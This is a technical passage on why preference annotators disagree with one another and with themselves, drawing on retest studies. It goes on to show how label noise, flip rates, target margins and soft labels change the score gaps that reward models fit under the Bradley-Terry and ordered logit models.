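One prompt asks whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift. One answer lists factors to consider in 356 words, and the other says in 53 words that it depends on the person. An annotator who wants a quick reply and one who wants help deciding could prefer different answers without either making a mistake.

The examples are more convincing than the percentages. Zhang and colleagues inferred the causes of disagreement from the answers, and they sorted only pairs on which annotators disagreed. Answers often differ in length, so length differences may be just as common in pairs that everyone agrees on. They also left out pairs where every preference was slight, which is where random error should matter most. Most importantly, the sample covers only disagreements about which answer is better. It excludes cases where two annotators both prefer the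 short answer, one "slightly" and the other "much", so it can't be used to determine whether differences in degree reflect taste, error or a different use of the words.

Dsouza and Kovatchev's students provide some evidence that much of their disagreement did not come from stable tastes. If it had, two people should tend to disagree about the same pairs whether they compare the answers or rate them separately. But the correlation between the sizes of the students' disagreements in the two formats was only 0.2. The test is imperfect, because two people can rate an answer very differently and still both prefer it to the other answer in the pair.

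Whether annotators disagree because of taste or error matters less than it seems for a developer who trains an ordinary reward model. The model gives each answer one score for everyone, so a label that reflects one person's taste makes that score less accurate for the next person, just as a mistaken label does. In both cases, 0.489 estimates how well one annotator's label represents the others. Averaging over more annotators also helps in both cases, because the average approaches the mean preference of the people from whom the developer recruits. But the average doesn't show whether they agree. A mean near zero can come from five people who see little difference between the answers or from a group divided between −3 and 3, and a single margin can't represent both.

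Agreement between annotators leaves 51% of the variance in the raw Nvidia labels unexplained, and the agreement data are compatible with any split of that variance between taste and random error. The split matters for whether people can grade their preferences consistently. If the unexplained variance were all taste, annotators who labeled the same items a second time would repeat every label exactly, whereas if it were all random error, they would agree with their own earlier labels no better than with another annotator's, at about 0.49.

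Annotators may also disagree for reasons other than taste or carelessness. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, point out that people often answer questions on which they have no opinion, and that annotators may read a word such as "helpful" as informative, emotionally supportive or practical. Real differences in taste might justify separate reward models for different users, while different readings call for better instructions. Labels from annotators who have no preference should carry little or no weight in training.

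Ghafouri and colleagues propose checks that could separate some of these cases. A developer can ask the same person again later, as *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) did after three days, or change the wording or the order of the answers. A person with no real preference should give inconsistent labels. But someone who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" would still label consistently, so the developer also has to compare groups of annotators or ask people how they understood the question.

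## Repeat judgements by the same annotator

Repeat judgements make it possible to divide the disagreement between annotators into lasting differences and passing error. Suppose that each label is the sum of the pair's true value, a lasting difference between this annotator and others, and a passing error that is new each time. On average:

squared difference between two people = squared difference between one person's repeats + 2 × variance of the lasting differences

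Suppose the average squared difference is 1.5 between two people's labels for the same answer, and 0.5 between one person's repeated labels. Then a third of the disagreement between the two people comes from instability in their own labels, and the rest is a lasting difference between them. The second number can't be calculated from most preference datasets because, as Ghafouri and colleagues note, the same person rarely sees the same answer twice.

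### The same pairs after three days

The most direct evidence comes from *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, in which people compared pairs of answers to questions from their own ChatGPT history. Only one answer in each pair drew on stored facts about the person. Participants could call either answer "much better" or "slightly better", or choose "about the same". Three days later, ten of them judged 75 of the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices.

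| First judgement | Same side on repeat | Rate | Rough 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Much better | 34 of 46 | 73.9% | 60–84% |
| Slightly better | 17 of 29 | 58.6% | 41–74% |
| Both | 51 of 75 | 68.0% | 57–77% |

Strong preferences look more stable, but the intervals overlap widely, and a difference this large would occur about one time in six even if the two true rates were equal. The real uncertainty is probably larger, because the intervals are calculated as if the 75 comparisons were independent, although each person contributed seven or eight on average. One or two erratic participants could have changed the rates a good deal.

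The rates also depend on how the researchers counted ties. All 75 first judgements favoured one answer, but participants could presumably choose "about the same" the second time. The paper counts a match when the person preferred the same answer in both sessions, so a tie is a miss, even though moving from "slightly better" to "about the same" is a much smaller change than switching sides. The paper does not give the number of ties, but they made up 18% of judgements in the main dataset. If a similar share of the 29 slight preferences, say 5, became ties, then only 7 reversed, and people who still had a preference kept it in 17 of 24 cases, or 71%.

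The 68% is probably a little too high for typical pairs. Strong preferences made up 61% of the repeated pairs but only 43% of the main dataset's judgements that favoured one answer. Weighting the two rates by the main dataset's proportions gives 65%.

All of these figures measure how consistently annotators chose the same side, but a target margin also depends on how often "much better" stayed "much better". A repeated label can only be identical if the annotator chose the same side, so at most 68% of the repeats can have had the same label as before, and the true share could be far lower.

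The researchers responded by evaluating their reward model only on the "much better" pairs. They describe its accuracy of 72.8% as approaching the retest rate of 73.9%. But a model's accuracy can exceed the retest rate, because a retest compares two noisy judgements, whereas a prediction has to match only one. If people chose the same answer 85% of the time, their repeats would match 74.5% of the time (0.85² + 0.15²), but a model that always predicted their usual choice would be right 85% of the time. The reward model may therefore have more room to improve than the 1.1-point gap suggests.

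### Choices repeated up to twenty times

Studies of moral choice have collected far more repeats. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked people which of two fictional patients should receive the only available kidney. In the larger of their two studies, 82 people took part in up to ten sessions over two weeks. The patients differed in features such as expected years of life gained and time on the waiting list. Six pairs appeared twice in every session, with the patients' left and right positions randomly swapped to make the pairs harder to recognise.

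On three easy pairs, where nearly everyone chose the same patient, participants made their own more frequent choice at least 99% of the time. On three controversial pairs, they did so 86% to 88% of the time. These percentages measure agreement with a person's usual choice, so they can't fall below 50% and aren't comparable with the 68% above. The published averages and standard deviations imply that two random judgements of the same controversial pair by the same person would match about 80% of the time.

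Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, ran a similar study with 404 people who completed three to five sessions. The average share of changed choices ranged from 6% to 20%, depending on the pair. They also used each person's choices on other pairs to estimate how much weight that person gave to each feature, then used these weights to calculate a Bradley-Terry score gap between the two patients in each repeated pair. People changed their choices more often when the gap was small.

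This is good evidence that stability of direction reflects strength of preference, because the gaps and the changes came from different comparisons. The percentages are less certain to carry over to answers from language models. Each kidney patient was described by only five or eight facts, and people took a median of five to seven seconds to choose in Boerstler and colleagues' larger study. Two long answers take longer to read, and annotators can overlook more in them. Keswani and colleagues also kept only those of their 1,410 initial participants who passed every attention check and returned for at least three sessions, and these people were probably more careful than average.

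### Ratings of similar items

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for repeat judgements on a finer scale in two existing datasets. In PRISM, people scored language models' answers on a 100-point scale, and in PluriHarms, people rated how harmful prompts were from 0 to 100. Both datasets contain ratings of single items, not graded comparisons. The researchers searched for similar prompts that the same person had rated and called two ratings inconsistent if they differed by at least 15 points.

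| | PRISM | PluriHarms |
|---|---|---|
| Inconsistent pairs of ratings | 136 of 683 (19.9%) | 240 of 673 (35.7%) |
| Median rate per annotator | 56.4% | 36.7% |
| Average difference | 23.7 points | 16.3 points |

The two PRISM rates are hard to reconcile. The most likely explanation is that the paper mixes two sets of data, though a median per person can also exceed the overall rate if the most consistent people contribute most of the pairs. An appendix reports 43,933 PRISM pairs at the same similarity threshold, of which 54.9% are inconsistent. The median of 56.4% and the average difference of 23.7 points both fit that set well. For the smaller set to have that average, its inconsistent pairs would have to differ by at least 59 points on average, but the 44 that the researchers examined closely differed by 35. The paper does not explain how the two sets relate.

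The search behind both PRISM rates matched prompts without requiring the answers to be the same, so neither rate measures how often people contradict themselves. A person can give a good answer 90 and a poor answer to the same question 40 without being inconsistent. Only 65 of the 136 pairs counted as inconsistent involved identical answers to identical prompts.

The PluriHarms rate has a similar problem. It comes from seven pairs of prompts, and in four of them the researchers judged one prompt more harmful than the other. One of those four pairs has a prompt about winning the trust of children under 12 and a prompt about winning the trust of teenagers. In 106 of the 240 cases counted as inconsistent, the annotator gave the higher rating to the prompt the researchers considered more harmful.

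The other three pairs are a better test, because the researchers considered the two prompts in each pair equivalent. An annotator's two ratings differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of cases. One annotator gave 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls and 0 to a differently worded request for much the same thing. These differences combine random error with reactions to the wording. People rated the first reactor prompt 15 points higher on average, so some of the difference came from a reaction to the wording that many of them shared.

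### The 44 identical cases

For PRISM, Ghafouri and colleagues also narrowed the 136 pairs to 44 in which one person had scored the same answer, from the same model, to the same prompt, twice. The two scores differed by 15 to 90 points. Because the researchers had selected only pairs at least 15 points apart, the 44 pairs can't show how often people are inconsistent. Working that out would also require the number of identical repeats with similar scores, which the paper does not report.

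The researchers sorted the cases by likely cause:

- They classed 25 as non-attitudes, meaning answers from people with no real preference. One person scored the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions.
- They classed 14 as constructed preferences, which people put together on the spot. Someone gave 87 and 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, which could seem either balanced or evasive.
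- They put four down to errors in the rating task. In one, the model had merely repeated the prompt, and the scores were 47 and 1.
- They considered one a real but unsettled opinion.

The percentages deserve little weight, though the extreme examples are striking. Three scores for one greeting make three pairs, so a single person may account for 3 of the 25 non-attitudes. The researchers also decided whether a stable preference was plausible partly from the type of content, so their finding that every inconsistency about a greeting was a non-attitude follows largely from their definitions. A person might also score the same greeting 100 after several bad answers and 10 after several excellent ones, as range-frequency theory would predict, without being indifferent to greetings.

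### Does inconsistency make people more lenient?

Ghafouri and colleagues report that the more consistent half of PluriHarms annotators rated prompts 13 points more harmful, on average, than the less consistent half did. They conclude that inconsistency biases ratings towards leniency rather than adding symmetric noise. When they simulated panels of five annotators, leaving out the less consistent half changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts.

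However, the measure of inconsistency behind these results is the variance of a person's ratings within a theme, such as self-harm, divided by the variance expected for a random set of prompts that the same person rated. It does not use repeat ratings, so large differences in severity between prompts can count as inconsistency. Suppose one annotator rates a cautious question about self-harm 20 and an explicit request for methods 90, while another rates both 95. The first annotator has far more variance within the theme and a lower average, even if both would repeat every rating exactly. Dividing by the random variance corrects for how widely each person uses the scale overall, but not for how finely they distinguish prompts within a theme. The 13-point difference may therefore partly reflect how much people distinguish degrees of harm within a subject rather than condemn all of it.

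### Similarity ratings repeated within minutes

Annotators were more consistent in a small experiment with exact repeats, reported in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (Qiu, Hu and colleagues, 2026). Eight annotators rated how similar two answers were on a five-point scale. Each saw three of the pairs a second time in the same round, in reverse order and after at least 12 other items. They gave the same overall rating in 16 of 24 cases. A day later they rated the same pairs for form and for meaning, and their repeat ratings were identical in 18 and 19 of 24 cases respectively. No rating changed by more than one point.

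A similarity rating judges how far apart two answers are, so although it isn't a preference, it resembles a degree label more closely than a choice between kidney patients does. The experiment also had three people rate each pair, so the formula at the start of this section can be used. In 21.9% of comparisons between two annotators, the overall ratings differed by at least two points, which alone makes the average squared difference at least 0.88. Eight of the 24 repeat ratings moved by one point, for an average squared difference of 0.33. By this estimate, at least 62% of the disagreement between people was lasting. The same calculation gives at least 61% for form and 72% for meaning.

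Labels collected weeks apart would probably match less often. The two rounds took about an hour in total, so 12 items would have taken roughly nine minutes, and annotators may have remembered some of their ratings. The scale is also coarse, with one point covering a quarter of its range. The eight changed ratings could therefore correspond to changes of up to 25 points on a 100-point scale, well over the threshold of 15 that Ghafouri and colleagues used. With only 24 repeats, the true share of identical overall ratings could be from 47% to 82%.

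### Why people change their answers

The idea of non-attitudes comes from the political scientist Philip Converse. As Ghafouri and colleagues recount, he found in 1964 that people's answers to some political questions correlated only weakly with their own later answers. Many respondents may have answered only to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. An annotator who must choose between two equally bland greetings is in much the same position.

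The psychologist Paul Slovic argued in 1995 that people often construct a preference when someone asks for it. They weigh real considerations, but which ones they weigh depends on the wording, the order and whatever else is on their mind. One sign of this is the preference reversal, in which people choose A over B but rate B higher. If a designer calculates margins by subtracting ratings, a reversal would produce a margin that favours B even though the person chose A.

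Inattention is a simpler explanation, but it probably doesn't account for all of the inconsistency. Ghafouri and colleagues report that inconsistency persists among annotators who pass attention checks, and that it varies with the content. The kidney studies support them, at least for short items. People who made the same choice on easy pairs 99% of the time can't have been guessing on more than about 2% of those pairs. For inattention alone to explain the 73.9% agreement in the three-day retest, people with perfectly clear preferences would have had to guess on about 31% of the pairs. Some probably did skim, since the answers were long, but guessing that often seems unlikely.

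Ordinary random choice explains more of the evidence. It predicts that people will switch more often when two options are close, as Keswani and colleagues found. Someone who chooses A on 75% of occasions will match their own earlier choice only 62.5% of the time, even with no lapse of attention or change of mind. A retest rate therefore also implies a score gap under the Bradley-Terry model.

Ghafouri and colleagues accept that training on such weak preferences can be reasonable, but they object that a random-choice model does not distinguish a weak preference from no preference, or from a systematic reaction to wording. Annotators without an opinion do little lasting harm to the direction of a preference. If enough of them label a pair, their choices split evenly and the fitted gap approaches zero, as it should. The degree label is more vulnerable, because one annotator without an opinion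 can still tick "much better", and Meta's large margins would turn that tick into a target of 3. Reactions to wording are harder to deal with, because they do not average out when everyone sees the same wording.

Some people also change their minds. Keswani and colleagues fitted a separate model to each person's choices in each session and found less agreement between a person's models when the sessions were further apart. Random errors alone would have produced the same agreement at any interval. Some participants appeared to simplify their decisions and consider fewer features in later sessions. Keswani and colleagues leave open whether a developer should train on the earlier choice, the later one or neither when someone's preferences change.

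### How to test the stability of degree

None of these studies reports how often annotators give the same degree of preference when they judge the same pair of answers again, although a developer could find out cheaply. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5% to 8% of each annotator's items, preferably in a later session and otherwise after at least 20 other items. In their example, 500 repeats add $250 to a project that costs $5,000. They consider 15 to 20 repeats per annotator enough for a reliable estimate of that person's consistency, which seems optimistic. Someone who matches 14 of 20 earlier labels could have a true rate anywhere from 48% to 85%. Twenty repeats would therefore be enough to identify an annotator who answers at random on a six-option scale, but not to rank the others by consistency.

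Amidei (2020), in *Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity*, objects that repeats take time and money and can tire annotators, which makes them less careful. He proposes instead checking whether each person's preferences are transitive, meaning free of circular choices like those in the study of bottled water. This check needs no second session, but it needs three answers to the same prompt, which most preference datasets lack. It is also a weak test on scales without a tie option, because random choices are transitive 75% of the time. Amidei considers the method unsuitable for such scales and less appropriate for vague criteria such as overall quality. In its present form, it also ignores the strength of each preference.

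Repeats remain the better test for degree labels. The figure to report is how often the degree matched, compared with chance, among pairs where a person chose the same side twice. If 61% of labels are "much better" and 39% are "slightly better", as in the three-day retest, degrees assigned at random in those proportions would match 52% of the time. Estimating the true match rate to within 5 percentage points takes about 385 pairs with the same side chosen twice. If people choose the same side 68% of the time, getting that many pairs takes about 565 repeats, or somewhat more to allow for clustering by person.

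## How label noise changes fitted margins

When annotators contradict one another or themselves, no set of scores can fit their labels perfectly. Training on such labels changes the gaps between scores, and the change can be calculated exactly for a single pair of answers.

Suppose many annotators label one pair, a share p of them choose A, and the reward model is free to give the pair any gap d. The average plain loss is

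−p log σ(d) − (1 − p) log σ(−d)

This is lowest at d = log(p / (1 − p)), the logit of p. If 75% of annotators choose A, the best gap is log 3, or 1.10. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, prove the same for a whole dataset. If any set of scores can reproduce all the choice probabilities in the data, the scores that minimise the plain loss do. These are the probabilities of the labels as collected, including errors.

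Real datasets have between one and five labels per pair, so nobody knows p for any particular pair. The calculation is still a useful guide because a network can't adjust each gap independently. It gives similar gaps to pairs it represents similarly, so their labels act partly like repeated labels on one pair. How closely a real network follows the single-pair results depends on how much it pools similar pairs and how much it memorises.

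### Reversed labels

Flip noise reverses the direction of a label with a fixed probability e. If σ(d) is the share of annotators who would choose A without errors, then the share of labels that favour A is

(1 − e)·σ(d) + e·(1 − σ(d)) = (1 − 2e)·σ(d) + e

as Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, write it. The fitted gap is the logit of this share. The last column of the table anticipates another kind of noise, which doubles the random error in every judgement.

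| True gap | Fitted with 10% flips | Fitted with 20% flips | Fitted with doubled noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.78 | 0.57 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 1.42 | 0.99 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 1.83 | 1.22 | 1.5 |
| 5 | 2.14 | 1.36 | 2.5 |
| No limit | 2.20 | 1.39 | no limit |

Random label flips shrink wide gaps more than narrow ones. With 10% of labels flipped, a gap of 1 shrinks to 78% of its size and a gap of 3 to 61%. No fitted gap can exceed 2.20, because even a perfect answer loses 10% of its comparisons with a terrible one. The result resembles response compression, although here the annotators didn't report how much better an answer was, and their only errors were random mistakes about which answer was better.

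A guess reverses the label half the time, so an annotator who guesses on 20% of pairs produces 10% flips. In the kidney studies described earlier, people guessed on at most about 2% of easy pairs. That would put the ceiling on the fitted margin at 4.60, which is high enough to have little effect. Annotators who skim long answers may guess far more often.

If the flip rate is the same for every pair and below 50%, pairs with larger true gaps still get larger fitted gaps. Xu and colleagues argue that the rate varies between pairs, and they estimate it for each pair from the length of the answers, how predictable the text is and how far apart the model already scores the two answers. When the rate varies, a pair with a larger true gap can get a smaller fitted gap. For example, a pair with a true gap of 3 and 20% flips gets a fitted gap of 1.22, while a pair with a true gap of 2 and 5% flips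 gets 1.68.

A developer who knows the flip rate can reverse the formula to estimate the true gap, but when the gap is wide, a small error in the observed share changes the estimate a lot. With 10% flips, an observed share of 86% for A implies a true gap of 2.94, 88% implies 3.66, and 90% implies an infinite gap. The estimate is also sensitive to the assumed flip rate. If the true gap is 3 and the developer assumes 12% flips when the real rate is 10%, the corrected gap is 3.72.

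Label smoothing, a common remedy, makes the shrinkage worse. It replaces each label with a soft label of 1 − e, which has the same effect on the average loss as flipping the labels a second time. At a true gap of 3 and a flip rate of 10%, smoothing lowers the fitted gap from 1.83 to 1.32. This may help to explain a result in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026), where smoothing at the true flip rate recovered none of the loss in performance from flipped labels, and a loss that reverses the formula recovered part of it. (Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, trains the language model itself on comparisons, with a loss of the same form.)

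### The unit of the scores

Annotators' judgements can also become noisier, even if no labels are flipped afterwards. If tiredness doubles the noise in their impression of each answer, the probability of choosing A becomes σ(d/2), so every fitted gap halves. On a pair where 90% of annotators chose A, the share falls to 75%.

Choices alone can't show whether the answers became more alike or the annotators became noisier. *The Missing Coefficients* (2026) states this as an identity in which multiplying the rewards and the noise scale by the same number leaves every choice probability unchanged. The Bradley-Terry model fixes the noise scale at 1 by convention, as *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* shows, so a gap of 2 from careful annotators represents a larger difference in quality than a gap of 2 from careless ones.

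Whether this shrinkage matters depends on how the developer uses the scores. A developer who generates several answers and keeps the best one only needs the reward model to rank them correctly. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) argues that this is all a reward model has to do, but reinforcement learning also depends on the size of the gaps between scores. It usually includes a penalty, of strength β, for moving away from the starting model. In the ideal solution, which Xu and colleagues set out, training multiplies the odds of producing answer A instead of answer B by exp(gap / β). With β = 1, a gap of 3 multiplies the odds by 20, while the gap of 1.83 that remains when 10% of labels are flipped multiplies them by only 6.

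A developer can fully compensate for doubled noise by halving β, but lowering β can't fully correct for flipped labels. If the developer lowers β enough to restore a true gap of 1, a true gap of 3 still acts like a gap of 2.36.

### Pairs that are hard to judge

Noise can also differ from pair to pair. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, models this with an attention multiplier, which is high when a difference is easy to notice and low when it takes effort to find:

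log-odds of choosing A = default + attention × true difference

The default covers influences such as the order of the answers. If it is zero, a pair with a small difference that everyone notices can produce the same choices as a pair with a large difference that few people notice. For example, an attention of 1 and a difference of 0.4 give the same log-odds as an attention of 0.1 and a difference of 4. The second pair might be two fluent legal summaries, one of which gets the verdict wrong. More labels from equally hurried annotators won't separate the two cases. They are also an inefficient way to learn which answer is better, since halving attention quadruples the number of labels needed, as Xing shows.

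Equal attention to every pair only changes the unit of the scores. Unequal attention can change the ranking, which is easiest to see with three answers to one prompt. Suppose A is the best and C the worst, and annotators notice only the difference between B and C:

| Comparison | Share that chooses the better answer |
|---|---|
| A with B | 55% |
| A with C | 55% |
| B with C | 80% |

Most annotators get each comparison right, but no three scores can reproduce these shares. The log-odds of A over B and of B over C should add up to the log-odds of A over C, which are 0.20, but they add up to 1.59. If the three comparisons are equally common, the best-fitting scores put B 0.21 above A, even though most annotators prefer A. These numbers are invented, but Xing's paper has an example with the same reversal.

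Pukdee and colleagues show that the compromise also depends on how often annotators make each comparison, since the loss gives common comparisons more weight. Most preference datasets have only two answers per prompt, so they can't contain this exact pattern. A similar distortion could still arise between kinds of answers, for example if annotators notice clumsy formatting more reliably than factual errors.

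Xing found some evidence of inconsistency in real votes. In data from Chatbot Arena, a public site where people compare answers from two language models, the inconsistencies around cycles of models (such as A against B, B against C, and C against A) were larger than sampling error would produce. Uneven attention could explain this, but so could differences in taste among attentive voters.

### Several people, one score

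Suppose half of the annotators have a gap of +3 on a pair, so they choose A 95% of the time, and the other half have a gap of −1, so they choose A 27% of the time. Together they choose A 61% of the time, which gives a fitted gap of 0.45. This is smaller than the mean of their gaps, which is 1, because the model averages probabilities, and a probability can't rise above 100% however strong the preference is.

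The fitted gap can have the opposite sign to the mean of the individual gaps. If one person has a gap of +6 and two have gaps of −1.5, the mean is +1, but A wins only 45% of comparisons and the fitted gap is −0.18. A developer who wants strong preferences to count for more therefore has a reason to ask people how strongly they prefer one response, although a gap of 6 shows that someone chooses consistently, which doesn't necessarily mean they feel strongly.

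Pooling annotators also shrinks the fitted gap when they all prefer the same response. If half have a gap of 1 and half have a gap of 5, the fitted gap is 1.83, below their mean of 3. A shared gap of 3 with 10% of labels flipped gives the same fitted gap, as does a shared gap of 3.67 with doubled noise. Someone who sees only the choices on this pair could not tell these three cases apart, even with a million labels.

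Sun and colleagues derive the Bradley-Terry model by assuming that each annotator has fixed biases about the two answers and would always make the same choice on a given pair. The only randomness is in which annotator gets the pair, so the fitted gap measures how many people prefer A. This can't be a full description, because people changed their choices in the retests described in the previous section. Differences between annotators and noise in each annotator's own judgements probably both contribute, and the two add up. Suppose each person's judgements contain ordinary logistic noise, and the differences between people follow a logistic distribution of the same width. If an average person has a gap of 2 on the pair, the fitted gap is about 1.35.

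### One label and no conflict

Sun and colleagues point out that in most preference datasets, annotators compare each answer with another only once. When nothing contradicts that one label, it implicitly sets the probability that the chosen answer is preferred to 1, which requires an infinite gap between the two answers' rewards (*Margin Matching Preference Optimization*, 2024).

Asking a few more annotators does not reliably make the fitted reward gap finite. If the true gap between responses A and B is 3, five annotators all choose A 78% of the time. If it is 1, they still do so 21% of the time. When all five agree, the loss has no finite optimum, so something other than the labels must determine the size of the fitted gap.

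One factor that may determine the gap is regularisation, a penalty on large values. If the training loss includes a penalty of (λ/2)·d² on the gap d, the best gap satisfies σ(−d) = λd. For the same annotator label, the best gap is 1.63 when λ = 0.1, 3.36 when λ = 0.01 and 5.2 when λ = 0.001.

The fitted gap also depends on when training stops. With very small steps of ordinary gradient descent, the training time needed for the gap to grow from zero to d is proportional to d + e^d − 1. A gap of 1 takes 2.7 units of time, a gap of 3 takes 22 and a gap of 5 takes 152. Because the gap grows roughly with the logarithm of training time, it looks settled while it is still growing.

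The degree label can still affect the gap in this situation. Suppose training stops at the moment when the plain loss has opened a gap of 3.0. The other losses would by then have produced these gaps:

| Loss on the single label | Gap when training stops |
|---|---|
| Plain | 3.0 |
| Scaled, weight 3 | 4.1 |
| Target margin 1 | 3.9 |
| Target margin 3 | 5.8 |

If an annotator wavers between "slightly better" and "much better" under Meta's large margins, the fitted gap moves by 1.9, almost the full 2 points between the target margins. Nearly all of the error in a single degree label therefore ends up in the fitted margin, at least when the gap can vary freely and no other label constrains it. Developers use adaptive optimisers and shared networks, so the figures in the table illustrate the mechanism but don't forecast actual results.

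Some corrections for flip noise make the lack of an optimum worse. Xu and colleagues compare ordinary DPO with rDPO, which changes the loss so that flips cancel on average. At a flip rate of 10%, the push to widen a gap under rDPO never falls below 0.125, however wide the gap. Their own loss puts the flip formula inside the logarithm, and its push fades as the gap widens. It also fades when the model strongly disagrees with a label, because the label is then quite likely to be a mistake. If the model puts the chosen answer 3 points behind, the push is 0.26 under their loss and 0.95 under ordinary DPO.

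More data helps, but less for wide gaps than for narrow ones. Sun and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, a neural network trained on enough comparisons recovers the true gaps. An error of one percentage point in the estimated choice probability changes the estimated gap by 0.05 near a gap of 1 and by 0.22 near a gap of 3, so large margins are harder to learn from choices alone. Sun and colleagues conclude that developers should compare answers of fairly similar quality.

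### What a target margin does to a disputed pair

The margin loss behaves differently from the plain loss when annotators disagree on direction. Suppose A wins with probability p, and every annotator ticks the same degree, with target margin m, whichever answer they prefer. The average loss is

−p log σ(d − m) − (1 − p) log σ(−d − m)

At the optimum, the push from the labels for A equals the push from the labels for B:

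p·σ(m − d) = (1 − p)·σ(m + d)

Writing t for e^d turns this into a quadratic equation:

(1 − p)·t² + e^m·(1 − 2p)·t − p = 0

For p = 0.75 and m = 0, the solution is t = 3, so the gap is 1.10, as under the plain loss. For m = 3, t is 40.2 and the gap is 3.70. In the plain model, a gap of 3.70 means that 97.6% of people would choose A, but only 75% did.

The next table compares the losses when every annotator ticks "much better" but they disagree on which answer deserves it.

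| Loss | 55% choose A | 75% choose A | 90% choose A | All choose A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.20 | 1.10 | 2.20 | no limit |
| Scaled, weight 3 | 0.20 | 1.10 | 2.20 | no limit |
| Small target margin, 1 | 0.37 | 1.78 | 3.10 | no limit |
| Large target margin, 3 | 1.55 | 3.70 | 5.08 | no limit |
| Soft label, 0.95 | 0.18 | 0.97 | 1.82 | 2.94 |

The inflation is proportionally largest for the least reliable preferences. With the large margin, a 55% majority gets nearly eight times the gap that the plain loss gives it. A pair on which opinion is evenly divided gets a gap of zero only if its labels also split evenly. If 20 annotators label such a pair, an 11 to 9 split can easily arise by chance, and it gives a gap of 1.55 in favour of the answer with more votes, compared with 0.20 under the plain loss.

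For large margins, the fitted gap is close to m + log((2p − 1) / (1 − p)), provided that p is clearly above one half. The log term is zero when two-thirds of annotators choose A, so the fitted gap exceeds the target margin when the share is higher and falls short when it is lower.

People who disagree about direction are unlikely to all tick the same degree, but this hardly changes the result, because the majority's degree largely determines it. If the 75% who prefer A tick "much better" (a margin of 3) and the rest tick "slightly better" (a margin of 1), the gap is 3.71 instead of 3.70. If the majority tick "slightly better" and the minority "much better", the gap is 1.71.

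The margin loss can use the strength of preferences to separate two responses when annotators are evenly split, which the plain loss can't do. If half of the annotators find A much better and the other half find B slightly better, the plain loss gives a gap of zero and the margin loss gives a gap of 1 in favour of A. This is an improvement only if both halves mean the same thing by "much" and "slightly".

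Random error in the degree matters less than error in direction when a pair has many labels. With p = 0.75 again, if each annotator's margin is 1 or 3 at random instead of always 2, the fitted gap rises only from 2.71 to 2.89. The same unreliable degree labels can therefore be nearly harmless if the network pools similar pairs, or pass almost all of their error into the gap if it memorises each one. Nvidia's filter pushes its datasets towards the second case for any one pair, because it removes disputed pairs and each remaining pair enters training with a single combined label.

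The scaled loss is the least sensitive to such errors. A weight that is the same for both answers cancels out of the optimum, and so does random variation in the weights if it is unrelated to which answer the annotator prefers. If annotators who prefer A use a larger weight than those who prefer B, the gap shifts by the logarithm of the ratio of the two weights. For example, if 75% prefer A and the weights are 3 and 1, the gap doubles from 1.10 to 2.20. The weight on a disputed pair can still do harm, because it gives that pair more influence over the parameters it shares with other pairs.

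Soft labels pull every gap towards zero, which is the opposite of what target margins do. A soft label of q has exactly the same effect on the optimum as flip noise at a rate of 1 − q. If 75% of labels favour A, a soft label of 0.95 gives a gap of 0.97 and one of 0.65 gives 0.30. The weakness of soft labels is that they can discount the same uncertainty twice, as a soft label of 0.65 does if "slightly better" judgements are already often reversed in the data.

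### From repeat judgements to gaps

A retest rate gives a rough idea of the gap that a degree label deserves on the Bradley-Terry scale. If a person chooses A with probability p each time, two choices match with probability

a = p² + (1 − p)²

which gives p = (1 + √(2a − 1)) / 2. The three-day retest from the previous section then implies these gaps:

| First judgement | Same side again | Implied p | Implied gap | Gap at the ends of the 95% interval |
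|---|---|---|---|---|
| Much better | 73.9% | 0.85 | 1.70 | 0.96 to 2.34 |
| Slightly better | 58.6% | 0.71 | 0.88 | 0 to 1.71 |

Taken at face value, "much better" deserves about twice the gap of "slightly better". Meta's large margins of 3 and 1 would be too steep, and 3 would be well above the implied gap of 1.70. But the intervals are wide enough to allow equal gaps or a much steeper ratio, and the conversion needs several assumptions:

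- The person's second choice doesn't depend on memory of the first, and their preference hasn't changed. Memory would make the implied gaps too large, and a real change of mind would make them too small.
- Both judgements are forced choices, although ties were probably possible on the second occasion. Leaving out the 5 ties supposed in the previous section would raise the implied gap for "slightly better" from 0.88 to 1.54.
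- All pairs with the same label have equally wide gaps. A mixture of half perfectly firm choices and half coin tosses would match 75% of the time and imply a gap of 1.76, which describes neither half.
- The degree says nothing about whether the first choice was typical of the person. In practice, someone is less likely to tick "much better" on an occasion when they pick the answer they usually reject. In the extreme case where they never do, the retest rate is p itself, and the implied gap for "much better" falls to 1.04.

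These gaps also reflect how consistent one person is. A reward model trained on many people's labels combines preferences that differ, so its fitted gaps should usually be smaller. The calculation is better for checking the order of magnitude of the margins than for setting targets.

### Learning the boundaries instead of choosing them

The margin, scaled and soft-label losses all use numbers that a designer picked. An ordered logit model instead estimates the meaning of the labels from the data. It assumes that an annotator perceives the true gap plus logistic noise, and that thresholds on the perceived gap determine the label. The questionnaire models in an earlier section have the same form with normal noise. In *Beyond Binary Preferences*, Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) apply the ordered logit model to reward models and learn the thresholds together with the scores.

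For a six-option scale, suppose "slightly better" covers perceived gaps from 0 to 1, "better" covers those from 1 to 2.5, and "much better" covers everything above 2.5, with the same boundaries in mirror image for B. The probability of a label is the probability that the perceived gap falls between its two boundaries:

P(A is "better") = σ(2.5 − d) − σ(1 − d)

With a true gap of 2, annotators would give these labels:

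| Label | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Much better | 38% | 1% |
| Better | 35% | 4% |
| Slightly better | 15% | 7% |

The total for A is 88%, which matches the Bradley-Terry model's prediction for a gap of 2. The direction and degree of a preference come from the same noisy judgement, so the model needs no separate rule to convert one into the other.

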